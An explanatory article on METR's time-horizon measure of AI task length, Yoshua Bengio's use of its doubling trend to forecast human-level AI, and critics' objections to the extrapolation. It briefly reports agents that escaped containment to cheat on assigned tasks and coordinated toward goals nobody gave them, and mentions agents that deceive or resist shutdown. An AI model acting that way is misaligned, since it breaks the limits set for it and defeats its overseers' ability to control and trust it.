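# Yoshua Bengio's use of METR's task-length trend, and the objections to extrapolating it

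## March 2025: how METR measured the length of tasks AI can complete

In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced a measure of AI ability called the time horizon. It is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which researchers predict an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

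Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, used the finding in his talks that year to argue that AI was closing the gap with humans in planning. The trend matters to the dispute over when AI will match people because task lengths, unlike percentage scores on a test, can be compared with real jobs, and a steady rate of growth can be extrapolated to a date. METR has continued to measure task length, most recently in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

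### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from an existing collection called HCAST. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from another collection, RE-Bench, and are machine learning research problems that each take a person eight hours. METR wrote the remaining 66, called SWAA ("software atomic actions"), which are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. It needed tasks this short to measure early models such as OpenAI's GPT-2.

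One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from example files how one data format maps onto another and write a Python program that does the conversion. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies on past data run thirty times faster, which requires writing custom code for a graphics chip. Software scores every answer, so no task depends on a judge's opinion.

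METR then needed a human baseline for each task, which was the time hired experts took to finish it. The experts had about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other experts' times. For the SWAA tasks, METR timed its own staff, because the usual set-up adds several seconds of overhead, which is longer than a two-second task itself. The study used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

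METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the time people took in successful attempts, because one very slow attempt distorts it less than an ordinary average. Only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and the rest did not count towards task length. METR had no usable timing for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their length. The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem. Critics later contested several of these choices.

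Finally, METR ran 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks, with about eight attempts by each model at each task. Kwa and colleagues published a revised version of the paper later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The revision covers a slightly different set of models, including OpenAI's o3, so a few of the headline numbers differ between the two versions.

### From success rates to a time horizon

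Human time turned out to be a good predictor of whether an agent would succeed. In the public announcement of the study, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the models of the day succeed almost always on tasks that take people under four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks above about four hours. To get a single number for each model, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the tasks get longer:

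p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. For each model, the fitting procedure picks the values of h and β that best match its record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

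The same curve also gives the time horizon at any other success rate. The formula implies that the odds of success are (h / t)^β. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is the task length t at which (h / t)^β equals 4.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the longest time horizon in the March study, reported as about 50 minutes in the abstract and 59 in the body of the paper. Its 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. The 59-minute and 15-minute figures imply a β of almost exactly 1 (with natural logarithms), so the model's odds of success are roughly 59 divided by the length of the task in minutes.

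| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

A curve with only two adjustable numbers smooths over the data at both ends and ties the 80% time horizon to the 50% one. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, by one of the study's main authors, METR (2026) pointed out that a model's 80% time horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks, because the whole curve flattens.

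The formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The assumption held fairly well over most of the range but failed between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

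### From time horizons to a doubling time

METR plotted each model's time horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same vertical distance. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line. The slope of the line is the number of doublings per year, and its inverse is the doubling time, or how long the best models' time horizon takes to double.

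GPT-2, from February 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six years later, had one of 59 minutes, about 1,770 times as long. That is 10.8 doublings in 72 months, or one every 6.7 months. The line through all the models gave a similar doubling time, 212 days in the March version of the paper and 207 in the revised one, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they doubled at about the same pace, every 204 days.

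Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's time horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's time horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the line moves up without getting steeper. A later reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

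Growth also seemed to have sped up. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and o3, with a time horizon of 110 minutes, was clearly above the long-run trend. METR had low confidence in the faster rate because only seven frontier models came out in 2024 and early 2025. Fithian's result is another reason for caution. METR's figures for the 2024 models run from about six minutes (Claude 3 Opus) to 39 minutes (OpenAI's o1), and much of that increase is in the range where extra minutes make a task only slightly harder for a model, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring progress by task length.

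METR checked its result on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test made up of real problems from open-source software projects. Growth was again exponential, but much faster, with a doubling time of around 70 days. METR suspected that the human times used for the test were inaccurate. They are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would need, and METR's own contractors took far longer on the easy problems. Four tasks in the "under 15 minutes" group took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two in the "one to four hours" group took between two and three hours, as expected. If the times for easy tasks are too short, the time horizons of weaker models are underestimated and the trend line is too steep. The check therefore supports exponential growth on a second set of tasks but provides little evidence of its speed.

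METR also examined how the models' behaviour had changed, which matters to anyone using the trend as a measure of planning. Its staff sorted 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 and 32 by o1 according to the cause of failure. Repeating an action that did not work caused 12 of the GPT-4 model's failures and 2 of o1's. Poor planning or a poor choice of tool caused 4 and 6 respectively, and giving up too early caused 8 and 16, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. METR attributed the longer time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, reasoning and tool use, but it did not measure planning separately.

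### METR's extrapolation

METR extrapolated the trend to a time horizon of one month, which it counted as 167 working hours. It chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with that time horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. An increase from 59 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 170, or 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes a little over four years from February 2025, so METR's central estimate was mid-2029. The revised paper gives the range as mid-2028 to mid-2030 in its discussion and as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in its introduction. Extrapolating from only the 2024 and 2025 models brought the date forward by about two and a half years.

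In the abstract, Kwa and colleagues predicted that, if their results generalise to real software work, AI will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. They acknowledged that the results might not generalise, because real tasks seldom come with automatic scoring and often involve other people, changing circumstances and mistakes with serious consequences. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite than on the less messy ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. The paper's date ranges exclude both this doubt and any future change in the trend, which METR said together accounted for most of its uncertainty.

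The extrapolation also went well past the data. The longest task in the suite took 30 hours, and only 14 tasks took eight hours or more. METR (2026) raised that number to 31 in the next version of the suite. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but growth that will later level off also looks exponential in its early years. METR conceded that its data could not show whether or when growth would level off.

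METR gave two versions of its headline forecast. Its announcement of 19 March 2025 says that agents will handle a large fraction of software tasks that take humans days or weeks "in under five years". The paper, dated a day earlier, gives "in under a decade" for the same tasks in the caption to its main chart. The caption's longer figure allows for the possibility that all the measurements are too high by a factor of ten, which would delay the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or about two years. The two statements are consistent, because adding two years to five still gives less than a decade.

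### Two common misreadings

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often think it means that an AI can work unattended for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the organisation keeps its current figures, describes the measure as one of difficulty and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also can't reach a long time horizon by doing many short jobs in a row. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

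A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do all work that takes a person two hours, even within METR's suite. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Time horizons can be very different outside software. According to the January 2026 note, they were fairly similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

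METR's experts started each task without prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. Agents also still fail half their attempts at tasks of that length, which rules out giving them work where an undetected error would be serious. According to the January note, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot say how long a task its agents could complete at 99%. To find out, it would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

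## How Bengio used the trend in his 2025 talks

Bengio began citing METR's study within weeks of its publication. In talks about the danger of AI agents that deceive people or resist being shut down, he used the trend to show that such agents could soon be capable enough to do serious harm. He drew stronger conclusions from it in some talks than in others.

### From TED2025 to the October interview

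At TED2025, on 8 April 2025, Bengio called planning and agency the main thing separating current AI from human-level cognition. He said AI was still weak at planning, but the duration of the tasks it could complete was doubling every seven months. Bengio's *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025) refers to METR's work only as "this study" and attaches no date to the trend. When he says that AI "might be just in a few years" away, rather than the decades or centuries researchers had expected, he is recalling his reaction to ChatGPT in January 2023, two years before METR published its measurements.

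Two weeks later, Bengio gave the opening keynote at the Singapore Alignment Workshop, a meeting of AI safety researchers run by the research organisation FAR.AI. (FAR.AI Staff (2025), in *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, put the workshop on 23 April, but the published talk is dated 22 April.) In the talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he named METR, called the curve "incredibly straight" and said that extrapolating it "means human level in five years". He added that nobody has a crystal ball and that the study covers "a particular family of tasks", but he still found it compelling as one of the few studies to put numbers on progress towards human level. He described METR's tasks as "planning tasks", whereas Kwa and colleagues had chosen them to capture the skills needed for research or software engineering.

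Bengio made a narrower forecast in a keynote at the World Summit AI conference in Montréal. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, he said that in five years AI "will be at human level for programming tasks".

Bengio presented the broadest version of the forecast on 3 September 2025, at the annual conference of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system. His slides, *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least at human level on all cognitive tasks. They list reasoning, planning and control of a body as the three main gaps. Under METR's chart, Bengio wrote "human level within 5 years". The chart's heading refers only to agency, but an audience that had just seen the definition of AGI could easily have taken the forecast to cover all cognitive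 work.

A month later, in *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), he added that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. He kept the five-year figure, although at the faster rate the same growth would take less than three years.

He was more cautious in *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published on 9 October 2025 by the Canada School of Public Service, which trains the country's civil servants. He said that researchers might hit a wall in six months, though he thought continued progress more likely, and that computers could match human cognitive abilities "in a few years, or perhaps in a decade or two". When he mentions the seven-month doubling, the video shows an excerpt from an article by Jean-François Lisée, who predicts that AI will equal the combined intelligence of all humans by 2035 at the latest because its "cognitive capacity" doubles every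 seven months. Lisée misreads METR's finding, which is a doubling in the length of tasks, not in intelligence. Bengio did not equate the two.

### The argument step by step

Bengio presented the argument in a few sentences each time. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Planning is the main remaining gap between AI and human cognition.
2. The time horizon measures planning.
3. The time horizon will keep doubling about every seven months.
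4. The time horizon that AI would reach after five more years counts as human level.

METR's data directly support only the third premise, and only for the doubling that has already happened. Its continuation is a forecast. Bengio gave his own reasons to expect more growth. He thought reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had overcome barriers that he had expected to last for many years. He also argued that companies have a strong commercial incentive to improve planning, because AI can't replace many workers without it.

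The claim that planning is the main gap is Bengio's own judgement of where current models are weak, though a review he later chaired partly supports it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that lose track of their progress on long tasks, and notes that a pop-up advertisement can derail an entire task. But it also lists weaknesses that better planning would not obviously fix, such as miscounting the objects in an image, stating falsehoods and failing at mathematics that needs a new insight. Inferring human-level cognition from human-level planning requires assuming that these gaps will close in the same period. The Montréal forecast avoids this problem because it covers only programming.

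Bengio also added the link between time horizons and planning. The link is plausible because an agent that can't plan will rarely finish a long task. However, an agent can also finish longer tasks by making fewer mistakes. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step of a task, it has a 50% chance of getting through about 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises that to about 138 steps, with no improvement in planning. METR attributed much of the trend to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. Rising time horizons therefore show that weak planning has not stopped agents from finishing longer tasks, but they don't show how fast planning is improving.

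### What five years of doubling amounts to

Five years at seven months per doubling is about 8.6 doublings, or a roughly 380-fold increase. A 50-minute time horizon would grow to roughly 320 hours, about two months of full-time work. Bengio did not give this figure when he drew his conclusion, or explain why it should count as human level.

One can make a case for using two months as the mark of human-level performance. Employers seldom give anyone a two-month task without dividing it up or checking on progress, so an agent that could handle such tasks could do much of what organisations ask of individuals. METR chose an even lower mark, one month, for its own extrapolation. But people pursue some projects for years and learn as they go, and a 50% success rate would be poor for many jobs. METR's chart has no line for human performance that could settle the question.

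The choice of threshold matters less than the speed of the trend. The table shows how long it would take to go from a 50-minute time horizon to various longer ones at the long-run rate, at the faster rate Bengio mentioned in October, and at half the long-run rate.

| Time horizon counted as human level | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
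| One working month (167 hours) | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 8.9 years |
| Two working months (320 hours) | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 10.0 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 3.7 years | 6.6 years | 13.1 years |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 4.9 years | 8.5 years | 17.0 years |

Setting the threshold for human level at a working year instead of two months adds only about a year and a half to Bengio's forecast. If the trend slows to half its speed, the wait doubles for any threshold, and most of the results fall within the "decade or two" of his October interview. With exponential growth, the forecast depends little on where human level lies, provided that time horizons are the right thing to measure and that growth does not level off first.

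### The view he was answering

Bengio used the trend to argue against the long-timeline view that AI matching humans at all cognitive work is decades away or more. He once held this view himself, and recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that human-level AI had seemed to him "plausible but decades to centuries away". His talks address this general expectation, which he had shared with much of his field, rather than any named critic.

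He had replied to that expectation at more length in July 2024, before METR's study. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions many debates with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, but addresses his replies to groups of objectors. To those who think AGI is possible but many decades off, he concedes that AI systems at the time did not reason or plan as well as people, and that closing the gap might take new breakthroughs. He then cites AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, as proof that machines can plan better than humans in a narrow setting. The missing breakthrough would combine such planning with the broad knowledge of a language model like GPT-4.

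That reply showed that the planning gap could close, but not how fast. The essay's chart of AI progress covered tests of vision, speech, language and mathematics. METR's study gave Bengio a growth rate for something close to planning, where he had conceded that AI was behind.

### A trend used for precaution

Bengio was arguing for caution more than trying to predict a date. In the Singapore keynote, he said that nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI beyond human control. He argued that when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, people should apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is a reason to hold back. He compared this to geoengineering, where scientists refrain from altering the atmosphere to cool the planet because they can't yet be sure from their models that it would do more good than harm.

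For this purpose, the premises need only have a real chance of all being true. Someone who gave each of the four a 50% chance, independently of the others, would put the chance of all four, and so of human-level AI within about five years, at one in 16, or about 6%. In an interview recorded in April 2026 and published by 80000_Hours (2026) as *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio said that "even a 1% chance" of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him. A 6% chance of human-level AI and a one-in-six chance that it leads to disaster would together give about a 1% chance of disaster.

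The date when human-level AI arrives matters in this argument because governments are slow. Bengio wrote in 2024 that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. If preparation takes ten years, it should start now whether human-level AI is five years away or ten.

With so low a bar, though, the case for precaution hardly depends on METR's trend. Bengio's earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* argued for taking the risk seriously on the grounds that superhuman abilities might arrive in a few years "but it could also be decades". The trend made an early arrival harder to dismiss. Precaution also has drawbacks, including delayed medical advances, which Bengio acknowledged in 2024 and thought should be accepted. A low tolerance for risk does not make the five-year figure a better forecast, and people who weigh the drawbacks differently have more reason to care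 whether it is a good one.

### What he kept and changed in 2026

Bengio still used the argument in January 2026, with more qualifications. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reports that he described a range of outcomes, from AI performing most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology meets unforeseen limits. In a podcast interview that month, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he called himself "fairly agnostic about timelines" but encouraged people to look at METR's curve. He said AI could plan about half an hour ahead, like a child, and would reach human level in about five years if the curve continued. He had also said five years in April 2025, so the implied date had moved from spring 2030 to early 2031.

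The half-hour matches the 80% time horizon of the best models at the time, which Bengio and colleagues put at about 25 minutes. Five years of doubling from half an hour gives about 190 hours. If the half-hour refers to that horizon, human level now meant completing tasks of a little over one working month at 80% reliability, whereas the spring 2025 figures had implied two months at 50%.

He had also come to doubt that "human level" was a useful description of AI as a whole. In the podcast he said that AI was unlikely ever to have the same abilities as humans in every area, so people should track particular skills, above all the ability to do AI research. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that at the India AI Impact Summit in February he called the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless", because AI would be very strong in some ways and very weak in others. This view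 fits poorly with the definition of AGI on his September slides. A forecast about planning could still hold, but it would not support a conclusion about human cognition in general.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, uses METR's trend but does not draw Bengio's conclusion. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report as chair, but it does not necessarily represent his views. The report extrapolates the 80% time horizon to software tasks of several days by 2030. It warns that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and repeats METR's caveat that real work is messier than the test tasks.

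The review differs from what Bengio said in January mostly in its labels. On the curve he described, a time horizon of half an hour grows to about 58 hours, or seven working days, by January 2030, and to 190 hours a year later. The review also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and treats all of them as plausible. In the scenario where progress continues at its recent pace, AI can do many month-long professional tasks but still typically relies on people for high-level direction. AI comparable to a human remote worker appears only in the scenario where progress accelerates, so the time horizon Bengio called human level falls below human level in the OECD's classification.

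In a post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio based his argument on what agents had already done. In the preceding months, some had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. He warned that such behaviour could become more severe as AI grows more capable. His warning depends on continued progress but not on any date for human-level AI.

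## 2025 to early 2026: objections to the tasks, timings and success rate, and the replies

Bengio's forecast takes two figures from METR's chart, the length of task AI can handle now and the rate at which that length is growing, and critics disputed both. Because growth is exponential, overstating the current length makes every forecast date too early by the same amount, while overstating the growth rate causes a larger error the further ahead the forecast goes. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether a given flaw affects early and late models equally.

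### Software tasks and other kinds of work

Soon after METR published its study, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked in an essay called *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why people were still writing their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. Its main answer was that time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. A similar calculation for chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s a time horizon of hours or days, although converting chess ratings to time is speculative. AI did worse on OSWorld, a test of simple jobs on a computer desktop, than its software time horizon would suggest. The tasks take people a median of 112 seconds, and people complete about 73% of them. The best AI systems completed a little over 40%, at a time when METR put their software time horizon at about an hour.

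METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, tested how far the trend extends by fitting similar curves to nine existing benchmarks. Time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from about 50 minutes to 200 minutes or more. Time horizons for operating a computer were far shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

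| Domain | Doubling time | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | About 4 months since 2024 | Timed experts for most tasks |
| Mathematics contest (Mock AIME) | About 3 months | Estimates based on the exam's time limit |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 2 to 6 months | The author's own usual times on practice problems |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | Similar to software | Length of recorded demonstrations |
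| Tesla's self-driving software | About 20 months | Distance driven, at assumed speeds |

These results answer part of Epoch AI's objection. A fiftyfold gap between desktop work and software is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, desktop work is about two years behind. Differences in growth rate matter more than such gaps. The 8.6 doublings in Bengio's five-year forecast would take 14 years at the growth rate of Tesla's driving software, though METR noted that Tesla is probably far behind Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis.

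The desktop results also bear on Bengio's claim that planning is the main gap, since on those tasks, at least, the main gap was in execution. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, even where the agent had written a detailed and accurate plan.

Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's method, objected to the comparison across domains in replies to readers on Transformer, an online publication about AI. He argued that annotators had guessed many of the human times, that the tests were as unrealistic as METR's, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of them. Much of this is fair. For one set of mathematics problems, the METR researcher who wrote the study timed himself on 28 questions. METR also acknowledged that the trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths. The agreement between domains is weaker evidence than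 nine independent measurements would be, but guesswork alone is unlikely to produce exponential growth in so many domains.

In some domains, the time a task takes humans barely predicts how well AI does on it. METR found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant relation to o1's success. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects more generally that scientific, interpersonal and computational difficulty have no common unit of time.

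In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found the same weak relationship between task length and success rate in office work. They asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to more than 6,000 largely text-based tasks drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations. Where the success rate was 60%, it was only about seven percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. On METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rate falls from 50% for one-hour tasks to 9% for ten-hour tasks.

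When the curve is that flat, a small gain in success rate shows up as a large gain in measured task length. In this data, task length doubled every 2.7 months, yet the failure rate would take more than two years to halve. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate. Their tasks came with all the necessary information and required answers of no more than 700 words, so the study did not test long work by agents. Even so, the results suggest that the time horizon is a better measure for software than for office work in general.

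Critics also objected to METR's choice of tasks within software. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results between two and four hours rested on six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could lengthen its model's time horizon by training on such contests. Witkin added that around a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Memorisation would raise the trend line without making it steeper if all models benefited equally, but it would account for part of the measured growth if newer models had memorised more. METR's published figures do not separate the two cases.

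The evidence therefore supports rapid growth in many domains, but not a single date for all of them. This seriously weakens the broad forecast on Bengio's September 2025 slides, but not his Montréal forecast about programming.

### The human timings

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* focused on the people whose completion times METR used to measure the length of the tasks. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they made 286 successful attempts at the longer tasks, about three per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin argued that most people would earn more by working slowly.

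His best evidence comes from METR's appendix. METR found that the engineers who maintained its code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors at fixing problems in it. METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Part of this gap arises because METR defines a task's length as the time it takes someone new to the project. This matters when a company is deciding whether to replace staff who already know the work. If those staff are 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors, AI needs another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings to reach a given task length, measured by how long the staff take. At seven months per doubling, that delays Bengio's forecast by 16 to 29 months.

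METR and its defenders replied that a constant error in the task times moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Witkin answered that the error may not be constant, because experts can't be much faster on very short tasks but might be much faster on long ones. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and the length of tasks AI can complete would be growing more slowly.

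METR's timings of longer tasks would have to be far too long to change the trend much. Suppose the timings are right for tasks of two seconds, which METR's own staff timed, but ten times too long for tasks of an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon would then have been about six minutes instead of 59. Time horizons would have doubled 7.5 times in the six years since GPT-2, or once every 9.6 months. At that rate, they would reach two working months a little over nine years after February 2025, instead of about five. If the timings of hour-long tasks were only twice too long, the doubling time would rise from 6.7 months to 7.4.

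Witkin offered no measurement showing that the error grows with task length, and the recordings give some reason to expect that it shrinks. Time spent on instructions takes up a larger share of a short task than of a long one. Removing that time would shorten the short tasks by a larger proportion, which would widen the range of task lengths and make growth look faster.

Witkin had also predicted that proper error margins for the human timings would be enormous. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling time, and including the uncertainty in those timings widened the margins on time horizons by only 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR had left out, raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out had made AI look weaker.

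ErnestScribbler suggested that more skilled people may have worked on the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time. If so, METR's times for those tasks are too short compared with its times for easy ones, and true growth is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

The long-run doubling time holds up well against these objections. The recent acceleration is less certain because it depends on long tasks. METR's January 2026 note reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of these tasks have no measured human time. In that month's enlarged task suite, Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that 29% of all task lengths were experts' estimates, not measured times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6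 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Statistical choices also matter more for recent models. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which makes little difference to a growth rate estimated over six years but is enough to affect one estimated from a few months of releases.

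### Messy work

METR had anticipated the complaint that its tasks were too neat. It listed 16 features of real work that tests usually lack, such as an environment that changes during the task, limited resources, and grading that is not purely automatic. It then scored every task of a minute or longer by how many of these features it had. No model in the March 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argued that this should have been METR's main result, since those tasks most resemble what software engineers do.

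METR replied that success rates had risen at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks. If that continues, messiness delays the forecast by a fixed amount, as a constant error in the timings would. But even the messier tasks are scored automatically and involve no collaboration with other people, so the comparison can't show how AI would progress on work with all of the messiness features.

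Epoch AI used email as an example of why the missing features matter. To answer a message about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it would need to know what the two people said. Writing the reply is a short task, but it may depend on knowledge built up over months. Better access to records would help, although Epoch AI pointed out that recording everyday conversations raises privacy and security problems.

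Automatic scoring may also affect the speed of the trend. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train a model on any task that software can score. The model tries the task repeatedly, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Models could then improve faster on such tasks than on work that needs human judgement. METR acknowledged in its cross-domain study that it did not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real work was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates.

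When people judge the work as a whole, scores fall. METR later found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, workers rated 60% of answers as usable without edits, but only 50% as at least equal to an average worker's and 27% as better. These results show how far automatic tests can overstate the quality of AI's work at a single point in time. To settle the argument about how fast AI is improving, researchers would need to apply the same human standard to successive models over several years, and METR did not add tasks scored by judgement until 2026.

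Messiness is a particular problem for forecasts about tasks of a month or more. METR observed in its January note that most projects of that length require collaboration, whereas every task in its suite is self-contained. Because none of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a human, METR said it could not tell from them whether an AI with a three-year time horizon would need the same feedback from a manager as a person, or none. It is also unclear how much feedback an AI that reached Bengio's two-month threshold would need.

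### The 50% success rate

An agent that fails half the time is useful only if someone can easily check its work or if failures do little harm. Epoch AI suggested that real tasks often require a success rate of 95% or more, as in driving, but acknowledged that the right figure is unclear in general.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to calculate what higher reliability would cost. Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. A radioactive atom behaves in the same way, with a constant chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% time horizon, h, is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of success on a task of length t is

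p(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing one day's work has a 25% chance of doing two days' work in a row. The time horizon at any success rate p is the 50% time horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% time horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% one, and the 99% time horizon about a seventieth. If time horizons double every seven months, the 80% time horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% one, and the 99% time horizon nearly four years after. If human level required 99% reliability, Bengio's five-year forecast would become almost nine years.

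Measured 80% time horizons can be used to test Ord's model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figure of 25 minutes for GPT-5. The table compares this figure and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result with Ord's predictions, and also gives the 99% time horizons implied by Ord's model and by METR's curve.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 59 minutes | 137 minutes |
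| 80%, METR's estimate | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
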